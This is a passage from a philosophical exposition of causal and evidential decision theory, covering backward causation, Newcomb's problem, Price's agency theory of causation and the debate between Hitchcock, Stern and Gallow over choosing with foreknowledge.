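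The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a successful attempt shows only that the choice did not cause the prediction on that occasion. Choices might still cause predictions when nobody interferes. Similarly, in forward causation, an event that usually has one cause may have another when someone prevents the usual one.

Schmidt retells a story by the philosopher Michael Dummett that suggests a stronger defence. The young men of a tribe travel for two days to hunt lions, hunt for two days and take two days to return. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, even though the hunt is over by the last two. In his experience, they have been brave when he danced and not when he didn't. He can't bilk this connection by finding out that they had been brave and then refusing to dance, because he doesn't learn how they behaved until they return.

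Price applies this defence to quantum physics. Bilking works only if someone can discover the earlier effect before the later cause occurs, and measuring a quantum system generally disturbs it. An experimenter may therefore be unable to learn the relevant earlier state without changing the rest of the experiment. In *A Neglected Route to Realism about Quantum Mechanics*, Price concludes that the objections to backward influence in this area, where valid at all, are "easily evaded on good physical grounds".

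The opaque box keeps the agent from bilking the prediction, or deliberately making it false, in the same way. The philosopher George Schlesinger imagined a perfect judge who looks inside before the agent chooses. If he tells her what he saw, she can bilk the prediction. Schlesinger thought the judge's knowledge ruled out backward causation even if he kept silent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, because a silent judge gives the agent no information she could use.

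Even if backward causation is possible, it may be unlikely. In a 1996 book, Price agreed with Paul Horwich that bilking made time travel very improbable, even if not contradictory. They reasoned that time travellers who set out to kill their younger selves would always have to fail, through an incredible series of slips and misfires. Nicholas Smith objected, as did Jenann Ismael in *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument* (2003), that such a series is improbable only if one already assumes there is no time travel. In *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel* (2026), Price accepts the objection but still considers it reasonable to find time travel highly implausible. He compares time travel to Aristotle's theory that heavier bodies fall faster, which someone could defend indefinitely by blaming every contrary result on an accident. His conclusion concerns time travel, not the quantum case,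 but an agent facing Newcomb's problem must make a similar judgement about whether her credence in backward influence is above one in 980.

### Transparent boxes and causal loops

Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the agent takes both if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. If the being predicts that she will take one box, it fills the second box, and she takes both. If it predicts that she will take both, it leaves the second box empty, and she takes only the second. Either prediction is wrong, so no being that fills the box according to its prediction can predict her choice correctly.

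Other ways of responding to what she sees cause no such trouble:

| The agent's policy | Predictions that would be correct |
|---|---|
| Always take one box | One box |
| Always take both | Both boxes |
| Take one if the second is full, both if it is empty | Either |
| Take both if the second is full, one if it is empty | Neither |

The difficulty remains even if the being's predictions are imperfect. If the being is right about this agent 99% of the time, her choice matches the prediction with probability 0.99. But if she carries out the last policy 99% of the time, her choice matches with probability 0.01, so the two assumptions are inconsistent. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, notes that the agent needs no special kind of free will to defeat a prediction she can see. A simple deterministic program could do the opposite of whatever it read.

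With an opaque box, the backward graph is *acyclic*, which means that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. A transparent box adds an arrow from P to B, because the agent responds to what the being has done:

B → P → B

Multiplying the factors for the variables no longer gives proper probabilities. With a perfect predictor, Pr(p | b) is 1 if the prediction matches the choice and 0 otherwise. Under the last policy, Pr(b | p) is 0 if they match and 1 otherwise. The product is therefore 0 for all four combinations, although the total should be 1. Under the policy of taking one box if the second is full, two combinations each have a product of 1. The total is then 2, and the graph does not determine which of the two will occur.

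Applying do(B) deletes the arrow from P to B and makes the graph acyclic again, but it also removes the agent's response to what she sees. Someone looking at a million dollars would calculate that the box is certain to be empty if she takes both. The backward graph gives CDT usable probabilities only if the agent cannot learn the prediction before she chooses. Schmidt's story meets this condition because the dwarfs' messages always arrive too late.

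### A quantum version

Cavalcanti describes a game that physicists could set up in an ordinary laboratory. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of boxes, and each is paired with one in Brisbane, where her friend Charlie is. Every box has a red button and a green one. Pressing a button releases a marble of that colour, marked +1 or −1, and destroys the other marble. Alice and Charlie press their buttons simultaneously, and the host, Bob, multiplies the two numbers from each pair. He then averages the products for each combination of colours and calculates

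F = ⟨red, red⟩ + ⟨red, green⟩ + ⟨green, red⟩ − ⟨green, green⟩

Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can also decline to play and take $1,000.

Suppose that the numbers are already on the marbles. Write a and b for the numbers in Alice's and Charlie's boxes, with a subscript for the colour. For a single pair, the formula becomes

a_r(b_r + b_g) + a_g(b_r − b_g)

Charlie's two numbers are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, which makes the whole expression 2 or −2. If the choice of buttons is independent of the numbers, F can't average more than 2. Yet almost everyone who plays gets about 2.83 and wins. Bob explains that the boxes predict which buttons people will press and their numbers are set accordingly.

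Real boxes could do this with pairs of entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked even when the particles are far apart. The buttons correspond to the choice of measurement and the marbles to its result. The limit of 2 comes from work that began with a theorem by the physicist John Bell, and quantum mechanics allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Physicists disagree about what causes the excess, and Cavalcanti argues that CDT's advice depends on the explanation.

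| Explanation of the correlations | Value of F that CDT expects | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Past events fix both the choices and the results ("superdeterminism") | At most 2 | Take the $1,000 |
| The correlations have no cause | At most 2, in Cavalcanti's view | Take the $1,000 |
| Each choice influences the distant result | About 2.83 | Play |
| Each choice influences the particles' earlier state | About 2.83 | Play |

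Superdeterminism corresponds to the common-cause graph for Newcomb's problem. Alice expects to win if she plays, but according to CDT she should treat the numbers as independent of her choices and so refuse. If she instead believes in backward causation, CDT implies that she should play.

Cavalcanti also argues that *any* nonzero credence in superdeterminism is a problem for a causal decision theorist. If that credence is e, she expects F to average at most 2e + 2.83(1 − e). This is below 2.83, so Bob can set the winning score between her expectation and 2.83. With his original score of 2.8, she would refuse to play once e exceeded about 3%.

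But CDT weights payoffs rather than values of F. Each rival explanation applies to all the boxes at once, so she should expect to win if the choices influence the results and to lose if superdeterminism is true. Playing is worth $1,000,000(1 − e) to her, so she should play unless e is above 99.9%. Bob can still exploit a smaller credence by raising the sure payment. If e is 5%, she values the game at $950,000 and would accept a sure $960,000 instead, even though nearly everyone who plays wins the million.

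More experiments would not change her mind, because every explanation in the table predicts the same correlations. Cavalcanti concludes that either CDT is wrong or a rational agent's bets depend on metaphysical beliefs that no observation can test.

Price prefers the explanation in which the experimenter's choice affects the particles' earlier state. He argues that superdeterminism needs a vast hidden structure of common causes to coordinate experimenters' choices with the particles they measure. Yet he also says that backward causation and predetermination are two interpretations of the same correlations, and that both involve the same "brute physical facts". If so, two people who follow CDT could agree on all of those facts and still receive opposite advice about Bob's game. This is less surprising if causation depends partly on an agent's point of view, as Price proposes in *Causation,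 Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011).

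## Whether causation depends on what the agent knows

Price ties causation to the agent's point of view because he thinks people get the concept from making decisions. If he is right, a causal decision theorist can keep her formula and still take one box, without believing that any process runs backward in time.

### Causes as means

In 1993, Peter Menzies and Price defended an *agency theory* of causation, on which A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price compares this theory to a familiar account of colour, on which a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions.

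The definition seems circular, because "bringing about" is itself a causal notion. Menzies and Price reply that people learn what it is to bring something about by acting, before they have any causal vocabulary, much as they learn what "red" means from samples. The definition also seems to exclude causes that nobody can control, such as the moving continental plates that cause earthquakes. Menzies and Price answer that such cases resemble others that people can manipulate. The philosopher James Woodward objects that a small model of a plate resembles the real thing in the relevant way only if the same *causal* processes operate in both. Price replies that Woodward's theory also has to extend causal claims to places where nobody can intervene, such as the inside of the sun, and that the agency theory can use whatever principles Woodward uses.

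The theory reverses the usual order of explanation. Causal decision theorists usually assume that it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B. Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, notes that the name "causal decision theory" reflects this assumption. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, ask whether A instead causes B because it is rational to do A for the sake of B.

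### A coin and a crystal ball

Price's main argument, in his paper on supernatural evidence, begins with objective chance. Lewis held that knowledge of chances should guide credences, and he called this rule the *Principal Principle*. Let H be an outcome and E the agent's other evidence. Then

C(H | the chance of H is x, and E) = x

Someone who knows that a coin is fair should therefore be 50% confident of heads, whatever she knows about earlier tosses. Lewis restricted the rule to "admissible" evidence. A reliable crystal ball that shows the coin landing tails provides inadmissible evidence, and someone who trusts it should expect tails even though the coin is fair. Lewis thought it an "obvious blunder" to remain 50% confident of heads then.

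Price then describes a bet. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Given the coin's chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails is worth $25. Satan then truthfully adds that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when you bet on it, but only about half the time otherwise. Using the 99% figure, betting on heads is worth 0.01 × $100 = $1, and betting on tails is worth 0.99 × $50 = $49.50.

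Now suppose that you may also decline to bet and receive nothing. Satan's information concerns what happens *if* you bet, but Lewis's formula for CDT uses unconditional credences. Price takes the unconditional credence in heads to be 0.5, because the coin is fair. CDT then recommends heads. His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's credences should match the chances she knows, unless she has inadmissible evidence.
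2. If she has such evidence, it is rational to act on it.
3. Satan's information is evidence of this kind, so she should bet on tails.
4. The option of declining a free bet makes no difference to which bet is better.
5. If the coin's result does not depend causally on her betting, CDT recommends heads when she has that option.
6. Therefore, either CDT gives bad advice or the result does depend causally on her betting.

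Lewis knew such cases were difficult and set them aside, saying he had "no firm views" about them. Price thinks Lewis was not entitled to do this, because Lewis's treatment of inadmissible evidence already implies that the agent should bet on tails.

The weak point is the fifth step, since the agent's unconditional credence in heads need not be 0.5. Let β be her credence that she will bet. Her credence in heads is then 0.01β + 0.5(1 − β) = 0.5 − 0.49β, which gives

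- betting on heads: $100 × (0.5 − 0.49β) = $50 − $49β
- betting on tails: $50 × (0.5 + 0.49β) = $25 + $24.50β

Tails is the better bet once β is above about 0.34. Both bets have positive expected value for every β, so an agent who expects to follow CDT should be nearly certain that she will bet. CDT with the ordinary concept of causation then recommends tails. Price could reply that people have no credences about their own acts while they deliberate, as he argues elsewhere in the paper. But if the agent has no credence about whether she will bet, it is unclear why her credence in heads should be 0.5, when she knows that the frequency of heads depends on whether she bets.

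### From the coin to the boxes

Price also describes a version with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. A fair coin tossed at midnight will determine whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000 (tails) or nothing (heads). Satan's crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both.

Ned Hall holds that there is no inadmissible evidence. He compares chance to an expert who is extremely good at judging what any piece of evidence implies. If Satan's information makes tails 99% likely for one-boxers, then the chance of tails given that you take one box is 99%. Taking one box therefore raises the chance of the million, and people ordinarily regard something that raises an outcome's chance in this way as a cause of it.

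Price proposes to treat causation in the same way and calls the result "EviCausalism". In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends causally on the act if an expert, reasoning from the deliberating agent's position, would take Pr(p | b) to differ from Pr(p). If the correlation survives in the agent's deliberation, the graph has an arrow from B to P, and

Pr(P = p | do(B = b)) = Pr(P = p | B = b)

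CDT and EDT then give the same values, and both recommend one-boxing. Two-boxers say that a one-boxer would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes, but Price's one-boxer replies that the opaque box would have been empty in that case.

Price does not insist on using the word "cause" this way. Lewis kept the ordinary concept of chance and allowed exceptions to the Principal Principle, while Hall changed the concept and kept the principle without exceptions. They agreed about what to bet. Price says one can likewise keep the ordinary concept of causation and allow exceptions to CDT, or change the concept and keep CDT without exceptions. He recommends one-boxing either way. He thinks the mistake is to keep the ordinary concept and allow no exceptions to CDT.

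### Which correlations survive deliberation

Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer. If every correlation counted as causal, a smoker could rid herself of the gene by giving up cigarettes. Price agrees that this would be absurd. He argues that a deliberating agent can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could find out before deciding, because she could find it out and then act so as to break the correlation. Following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he says that agents see their own acts as having no causes. Stern also draws on this conception of choice in his treatment of foreknowledge.

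This argument doesn't separate the gene from the money. A genetic test could reveal the gene in advance, just as looking inside the box could reveal the million. Price's other test is more useful. Suppose a random device determines who smokes. The people assigned to give up smoking would be expected to have the gene as often as anyone else, so giving up is no evidence of lacking it. Now suppose the device determines who takes one box. If the predictor is a seer who foresees even random choices, the people assigned to one box will still usually find the million, and Price recommends one-boxing.

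Price concedes that a more realistic predictor would "fail dismally" to predict random choices. A being that studied people's brains might be right about 99% of ordinary choices but only half of random ones. His test then favours two-boxing, as ordinary CDT does. His view therefore disagrees with ordinary CDT only about predictors with extraordinary powers, and many people would already suspect backward causation in those cases. The test is also hard to apply to Nozick's original story, in which the being leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random.

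### Control over beliefs and control over boxes

Woodward objects that causal relations would hold even if people had different beliefs or did not exist. He calls denying this "a bizarre and magical way of thinking". Price agrees that there were causes before there were agents, just as there were red sunsets before anyone saw them, because we describe the distant past using our present concepts. He also compares causes to foreigners. Foreigners are real, but people across the border call us foreigners. Likewise, he argues, creatures who experienced time in the opposite direction would disagree with us about which of two events was the cause, and neither side would be objectively right.

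That deals with a world without agents, but Newcomb's problem raises a more specific difficulty. Suppose the agent lifts the lid and sees the million. Her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so by Price's definition it no longer causes the money to be there. Yet the prediction and the money are the same as before she looked. Price acknowledges that the transparent-box version is puzzling, and asks whether an agent in it could believe both the story about the predictor and that she has a choice. A two-boxer can say more simply that looking changed only what the agent knew.

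Gallow thinks that intuitions like Price's confuse control over one's beliefs with control over the world. In his example, you may take either of two boxes, Lefty or Righty, which have the same contents. Yesterday a reliable predictor put $100 in each if it expected you to take Lefty, and $10 in each if it expected you to take Righty. According to EDT, Lefty is worth $90 more than Righty if the predictor is perfect. According to ordinary CDT, the two are equally good, because you get the same amount from either. Leaning towards Lefty makes you more confident that the boxes contain $100, but it doesn't put any money in them. Whether a friend looking inside saw $100 or $10 in each box, she would think it a waste to pay $90 to take Lefty rather than Righty.

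Woodward also argues that a free act can be correlated with an outcome it does not cause. If an experimenter freely gives patients a useless drug and they recover because of the placebo effect, taking the drug is correlated with recovery even though the drug does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* likewise argues that free action cannot have the central role that Menzies and Price give it, and that the theory is better stated in terms of interventions. This objection is a problem for the agency theory as a general account of causation, but it matters less for choosing between acts, because giving the drug is an effective means to recovery.

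### Why follow causes at all?

Price and Liu answer such objections with a challenge based on a 1954 example from Dummett. Dummett imagines finding that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it, and he can find no ordinary explanation. He thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!", although he called the connection only "quasi-causal". Ten years later he was willing to speak of backward causation.

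Price and Liu suppose that saying "Click!" costs twopence. A two-boxer should advise Dummett to save his money, because the bill is either in the envelope or not. They ask how she knows that saying "Click!" doesn't prevent the bill. If she relies on a rule such as "causes come before their effects", she must explain why that rule should govern rational choice, when people who say "Click!" pay fewer bills. If she instead decides what counts as a cause by asking what it is rational to do, she can't use CDT to show that saying "Click!" is irrational. They add that appealing to what would have happened if Dummett had kept quiet doesn't help her, because that is also in dispute.

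The example of Gallow's friend suggests an answer that does not use the word "cause". A friend who could see into the envelope would advise Dummett to save his twopence, whatever was in it. She could even reason as EDT recommends, because once she knows the contents, his saying "Click!" gives her no more evidence about them. The same is true of a friend who has looked into the opaque box, who would always advise taking both boxes. But a friend who knew how the coin would land would not always recommend heads in Price's betting game. This difference is a reason to act on Satan's evidence about the coin while still taking both boxes, a combination that Price considers a muddle.

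### EDT under another name

Price adds an arrow from the act to the prediction in the causal model, and leaves the decision rule and the option variable unchanged. He expects both sides to call this a "verbal trick". In ordinary backward causation, people who include the arrow disagree with people who omit it about how the being makes its predictions. Price's arrow requires only that the act remain evidence about the prediction while the agent deliberates. Because he defines causal dependence by the conditional probabilities that EDT uses, CDT and EDT always recommend the same act.

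He summarises the relation as CDT = EDT + CP, where CP is the principle that an agent's causal beliefs should guide her credences about outcomes given her acts. On this view, causal beliefs are still useful because most people reason more reliably about causes than about probabilities, much as programmers work more easily in C++ than in machine code. For example, someone who knows that a gene causes both smoking and cancer is less likely to conclude that giving up smoking would protect her.

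Still, the charge is largely correct. *Egan and Agents* discusses Price's argument as a defence of EDT, and Price and Liu write that if the two theories ever disagree, EDT takes precedence. Price is also indifferent to the word "cause". He gives the same advice to take one box to a reader who rejects his definition and keeps the ordinary concept, and for that reader the advice must rest on the evidence alone. His proposal extends CDT only if the theory is identified with its formula. If CDT is instead the view that an option is good *because* of what it causes, Price has replaced it with a version of EDT restricted to the correlations that survive deliberation.

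## Choosing with knowledge of the future

Crystal balls pose a problem for CDT even when choices have only ordinary effects. CDT evaluates options by what each would bring about, but an agent who trusts a crystal ball already knows part of what will come about. Gallow calls this *foreknowledge* if the future event causes her to know about it. Someone who has watched next winter's snow in Toronto in a crystal ball has foreknowledge, while someone who expects snow there because of past winters does not.

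In 1981, Lewis called decisions made with knowledge of the future "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". The following year he described one in a letter, which Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) quote in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*. You will fight in a battle tomorrow. Armour would greatly improve your chances of surviving, but it would cost everything you have. You then receive reliable news from the future that you will survive, but you don't learn whether you bought the armour. Lewis had "no idea" whether buying it would be rational, and saw "excellent reasons both ways".

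Gallow's numbers for the case show why. The chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without, and your life is worth 10 to you and your savings 1. If you weight the outcomes by these chances, buying the armour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and not buying it is worth 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2. If you take your survival as given, buying is worth 10 and not buying is worth 11. The disagreement is over whether to hold your survival fixed when comparing the options, even though they affect it.

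### Supposing the act before using the evidence

An agent who applies CDT has to update on her evidence and also suppose each act. With ordinary evidence, the order of these steps makes no difference. If she learns that she has a certain gene and then supposes that she smokes, the supposition doesn't change whether she has the gene, so she would get the same probabilities by supposing first and updating afterwards. The order can matter when the evidence is about an effect of the act, because supposing a different act may make what she has learned false.

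Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends Meek and Glymour's treatment of options as interventions to crystal balls and time travellers. His method is to intervene first and condition on the evidence second. With A for the act, O for the outcome, F for the foreknowledge and V for value, the formula is

H(a) = Σₒ Pr(O = o | do(A = a), F) × V(a, o)

A case that Stern (2021) calls Future Medical Results 1, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, shows the method at work. Smoking causes lung cancer, but only by blackening the lungs:

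smoking → black lungs → cancer

An oracle tells you that, according to a future medical test, your lungs will blacken. You would enjoy everything else about smoking.

Suppose that smoking blackens the lungs 90% of the time and abstaining 10% of the time, and that black lungs lead to cancer half the time and clear lungs never do. If you first condition on the oracle's news that your lungs will blacken and then intervene, the intervention resets the state of your lungs, so the risk of cancer is 45% if you smoke and 5% if you abstain. In Hitchcock's order, you first suppose that you smoke or abstain and then learn that your lungs will blacken, so the risk is 50% either way. Smoking makes no difference to this risk, so you may as well smoke if you enjoy it. Stern shares this intuition. He justifies Hitchcock's order on the grounds that choosing *is* intervening, so your evidence describes a world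 in which you have intervened.

The same method handles a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. An agent can travel by time machine to the Library of Alexandria just before the recorded date of the fire that destroyed it. She can send a fleet of fire engines to try to save the whole library, or go herself and steal one treasured volume. Egan thinks she should steal the volume, because she knows the library burned. The fire is in the past, but it counts as a possible effect of her choice, so her history books give her the same kind of evidence as a crystal ball.

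Hitchcock gives the outcome three values: no volumes saved, one saved, or all saved. The records rule out the last. Suppose the engines would normally save everything with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and a theft would succeed with probability 0.8. The whole library is worth 1,000 and one volume is worth 1. Before she considers the records, sending the engines has an expected value of 900 and the theft 0.8. If she supposes that she sends the engines and then conditions on the library's destruction, the only remaining possibility is that they fail, so sending them is worth 0, while the theft is still worth 0.8.

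The result requires great confidence in the records. With these numbers, if a rescued library had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being recorded as burned, the engines would again be the better choice.

### Common effects and false correlations

Hitchcock's method fails when the foreseen event has a second cause. The event is then a *collider*, a variable with arrows into it from two others. Learning the value of a collider can make its causes correlated even if they are otherwise independent.

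Stern's example is Fiona, who eats lunch at one restaurant and dinner at another. The restaurants have different suppliers, so contaminated food at one is no evidence about the other. The next day she has food poisoning:

lunch → food poisoning ← dinner

Suppose each meal had an independent 10% chance of being contaminated, and nothing else could have made her ill. Once she is ill, she should think it about 53% likely that dinner was contaminated. Her illness also makes the safety of lunch evidence about dinner, so if she then learns that lunch was safe, she should be certain that dinner was contaminated.

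Colliders can produce Newcomb problems without any foreknowledge. On the planet where Stern's character Muggsy lives, two genes cause shortness. One also disposes people to smoke and the other to get lung cancer, and smoking itself does not cause cancer:

smoking ← gene 1 → shortness ← gene 2 → cancer

Muggsy knows that he is short, and he dislikes smoking. If he abstains, he probably lacks the first gene, which makes the second gene a more likely explanation of his height. EDT therefore gives him a reason to smoke. An intervention on smoking removes this reason by cutting the arrow from the first gene to smoking. That is enough because his height is not an effect of smoking.

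In Future Medical Results 2, the collider *is* an effect of the choice. Smoking blackens the lungs and black lungs cause cancer, as before, but now a gene also blackens the lungs while directly protecting against cancer:

smoking → black lungs ← gene, black lungs → cancer, gene → cancer

The oracle again says that your lungs will blacken. Suppose that one person in ten has the gene, that smoking and the gene each always blacken the lungs and nothing else does, and that black lungs lead to cancer in 50% of people without the gene and 10% of people with it. In Hitchcock's method, if you suppose that you smoke, the news doesn't change the probability that you have the gene, and your risk of cancer is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. If you suppose that you abstain, only the gene could blacken your lungs, so your risk is 10%. Part of this apparently strong reason to abstain is an illusion, because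 abstaining can't give you the gene.

Stern credits Nevin Climenhaga with a simpler case, Fallen Door. Tonight a burglar will choose one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random, break down its door if necessary, and take everything he can. Your crystal ball shows your front door lying broken tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little. A broken door would not deter the burglar.

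kick → broken door ← burglary

Suppose you lose 1 by kicking the door and 1,000 if you are burgled, and that nothing else could break the door. If you don't kick it, the burglar must break it, so you expect to lose 1,000. If you do kick it, your kick already explains what the crystal ball showed, and the risk of burglary stays at 1 in 1,000, so you expect to lose 1 from the kick and 1 from the risk of burglary. Hitchcock's method therefore favours kicking by 998, even though the kick doesn't affect which house the burglar picks.

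### Updating on an intervention

Stern proposes to treat the evidence in the same way as the act. You don't condition on the fact that the door is broken. You condition on an intervention that breaks it:

S(a) = Σₒ Pr(O = o | do(A = a), do(F)) × V(a, o)

This second intervention cuts the arrows into the door from both the kick and the burglar, so the door no longer connects them.

| Fallen Door | Don't kick | Kick |
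|---|---|---|
| Condition on the broken door | −1,000 | −2 |
| Update on an intervention that breaks the door | −1 | −2 |

You should now leave the door alone. In the second medical case, an intervention on the lungs leaves the probability of the gene at 10% whatever you do. The risk of cancer is then 46% either way, so you may smoke. The method is general because an intervention on an effect of the act is not itself caused by the act, so it can't be a collider between the act and anything else.

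This approach is harder to apply when the news is incomplete. The records of Alexandria, for example, rule out one outcome and leave two. An intervention normally sets a variable to one definite value, so Stern uses a weaker "manipulation" that excludes a value without choosing among the others. Many manipulations do this, and they can lead to different probabilities. He and Stephan Hartmann have been working on a rule for selecting the one that changes the agent's earlier probabilities least.

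A more basic objection is that Stern has the agent assume more than her evidence shows. He has her suppose that the door breaks for reasons unrelated to kicks and burglars, but the crystal ball shows only a broken door. If she has decided not to kick, she should be sure that the burglar is coming, yet Stern's calculation puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. He agrees that she should not believe this figure and wants her to use it only for deciding.

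Stern justifies this with a view of choice that he finds in Ramsey. Ramsey held that an agent's present choice is irrelevant, *for her*, to anything in the past, though it may later serve her or someone else as a sign of the past. Stern extends this to whatever the agent already takes as settled, including anything she has foreseen. In his view, a genuine choice must be independent both of its causes and of everything the agent has evidence about. Treating the choice as an intervention secures the first kind of independence. To respect the second, she should ignore possibilities in which her own choice makes the prophecy true.

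Stern acknowledges that this may be the start of an argument against CDT. Meek and Glymour had seemed to get causal recommendations from ordinary conditional probabilities just by redescribing the options. With foreknowledge, anyone who wants to get them this way must also give up the standard rule for learning from evidence. Stern also grants that his update can discard useful information. The news about your lungs might be a sign of a condition that changes what smoking would do to you, and an intervention on the lungs would erase that sign.

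The method also applies to more ordinary cases. Suppose a medical article gives you a causal model with a variable for whether a person's lungs *will* be black, and you know from a scan that yours already are. The model has no variable for the present state of your lungs, so you have to enter the scan result as information about the future. Conditioning on it produces the false connection between smoking and the gene, while intervening on it gives the right answer, because your lungs are black for reasons that don't depend on what you do next. Doctors and policy-makers face the same problem when they fit a general model to a particular patient or economy. Here Stern's update also gives you the right beliefs, so the objection about evidence does not arise.

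In a later paper, *The Chances of Choices*, Stern (2024) tries to derive the independence from a claim about chance. An oracle has told a pregnant agent that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies are more likely to survive if the cause was smoking than if it was a genetic condition. She would rather not smoke, and smoking can't change the baby's genes, but it would be evidence that the baby doesn't have the condition. Stern considers a condition he calls "chance indifference", under which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance just before the agent decides.

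A genuine choice between two options requires each to have a chance of 0.5. If 30% of smokers' babies and 10% of other babies are underweight, the oracle's news that her baby will be underweight raises the chance that she will smoke from 0.5 to 0.75. Her choice is therefore not genuine if the baby's weight will result from it. Stern concludes that she should deliberate as if the baby will be underweight for some independent reason, and not smoke. His weaker condition of chance transparency would not give this result, because it requires only that she know the chances, and she could know that the chance was 0.75.

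Chance indifference is a very demanding condition. A woman who has smoked twenty cigarettes a day for years is much more likely than not to smoke the next one, and most people would say she still has a choice about it. Stern does not insist on the condition, but he says that if it is false, that counts against trying to derive causal recommendations from interventions and conditional probabilities.

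### Whether the problem is new

Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no new problem for CDT. He thinks some of the cases are harmless, others involve mistakes about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the rest are old problems with foreknowledge added.

In Sticker, one of the harmless cases, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One gift contains this year's most popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, which doesn't affect who opens which. An oracle tells you that the gift you put the sticker on will contain the toy.

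Before the oracle spoke, you thought each gift equally likely to hold the toy. In Hitchcock's method, you suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift, add the oracle's news, and become certain that the toy is yours. If you instead suppose that you put it on your sister's gift, you become certain that the toy is hers. So, by this method, you should put the sticker on your own gift if you want the toy. Gallow objects that Santa has already packed the gifts, so the sticker can't change which one holds the toy. He compares the case to his example No Difference, in which taking the box Lefty rather than Righty is good news but gets you no more money.

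In Gallow's formulation of CDT, the agent first updates on *all* her evidence, including foreknowledge, and then supposes each act. Let c be your credence, after hearing the oracle, that you will put the sticker on your own gift. Then c is also your credence that that gift contains the toy. The sticker would not move the toy, so if the toy is worth 1 to you, both acts are worth c.

The same procedure deals with Fallen Door. Let q be your credence, after looking into the crystal ball, that the burglar will come. Kicking the door would not change his choice of house, so your expected loss is 1 + 1,000q if you kick it and 1,000q if you don't. You should therefore leave the door alone whatever q is, and you can keep believing what the crystal ball supports. Stern needs a special update to reach this conclusion only because he wants to derive it from conditional probabilities.

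### What would have happened

Gallow's solution depends on the term would_A, which specifies what would result from each act in each possible world. In a case he calls Foreknown Loss, someone offers you a bet that wins $100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails. An oracle tells you the coin will land tails. You should obviously refuse, but the philosopher Jack Spencer worries that CDT implies that you should accept if the chance of heads is still 50%.

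It does, if would_A simply reports chances. Betting would then have a 50% chance of winning in every world, including those where the coin lands tails, and would always be worth $25. Gallow thinks this misdescribes what would happen. If you turn down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, people will tell you that you would have won, not that you would have had a 50% chance. They hold the result fixed because the bet had no influence on it. He makes this a constraint, called Causal Independence. If the choice has no influence on whether φ is true, then for every act A

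would_A(w)(φ) = 1 if φ is true in w, and 0 if φ is false in w

He also accepts Strong Centering, the principle that if you do A in world w, then w is the world that would result from doing A there. It is not enough by itself. In the table, c is your credence that you will bet.

| What would_A assumes about the coin | Value of betting |
|---|---|
| It would have an even chance of heads in every world | $25 |
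| The same, but with Strong Centering | $25 − $75c |
| It would land as it actually lands (Causal Independence) | −$50 |

In the middle row, you should bet if c is below one third, even though you know you would lose. Only the last row gives the right advice for every c. CDT's formula is the same in every row, so Gallow treats the wrong advice as a problem for theories of *subjunctive supposition*, which describe what would be true if something else were true.

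Causal Independence does not settle the case of the armour, since armour does affect survival. Strong Centering still applies. If you buy the armour and survive, then going without it would have given you only a 10% chance. If you survive without it, buying it would have wasted your savings and exposed you to a 10% risk of death. With c as your credence that you will buy, the values are

- buying: 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c
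- not buying: 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

Buying is better if c is above one fifth, and not buying is better if c is below one fifth. So whichever option you become confident you will take is the better choice, which fits Lewis's remark about excellent reasons both ways.

Foreknowledge can also make each option look worse as you settle on it. In another of Gallow's cases, you must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two thirds of the time, or a white coin, which lands tails two thirds of the time. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you win and lose nothing. An oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. Flipping black is then worth $30 − $120c, where c is your credence that you will flip it, and flipping white is worth $0. If you expect to flip black, white is better. If you are nearly sure you will flip white,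 the oracle was probably talking about the white coin, so black looks like a good bet again.

This is the instability of Death in Damascus, where the man wants to change course whenever he settles on a city. Gallow thinks it is a real fault in CDT, but one that arises even without crystal balls. His thesis is therefore weaker than it first sounds, because he claims only that anyone who repairs CDT's advice about Damascus will probably have to repair its advice about the armour and the coins too. He doesn't claim that this advice is satisfactory.

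### Knowing that one will choose badly

Gallow and Stern disagree most sharply about the first medical case. Suppose that hardly anything except smoking turns lungs black. Stern still advises smoking, since your lungs will blacken "no matter what you do". Gallow replies that you know only that they *will* blacken. If you smoke and die of cancer, a friend could truly say that you would have lived if you had not smoked.

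He compares this to the case of a man who knows he is going to sleep in and miss an important meeting. The man reasons that he may as well stay in bed, since the meeting was his only reason to get up and he is going to miss it anyway. It is true that he will miss it, but only because he is about to be irrational. If he got up, he would no longer know that he was going to miss the meeting. Likewise, if you firmly decide not to smoke, you should begin to suspect that the oracle was wrong or that you misremember what it said.

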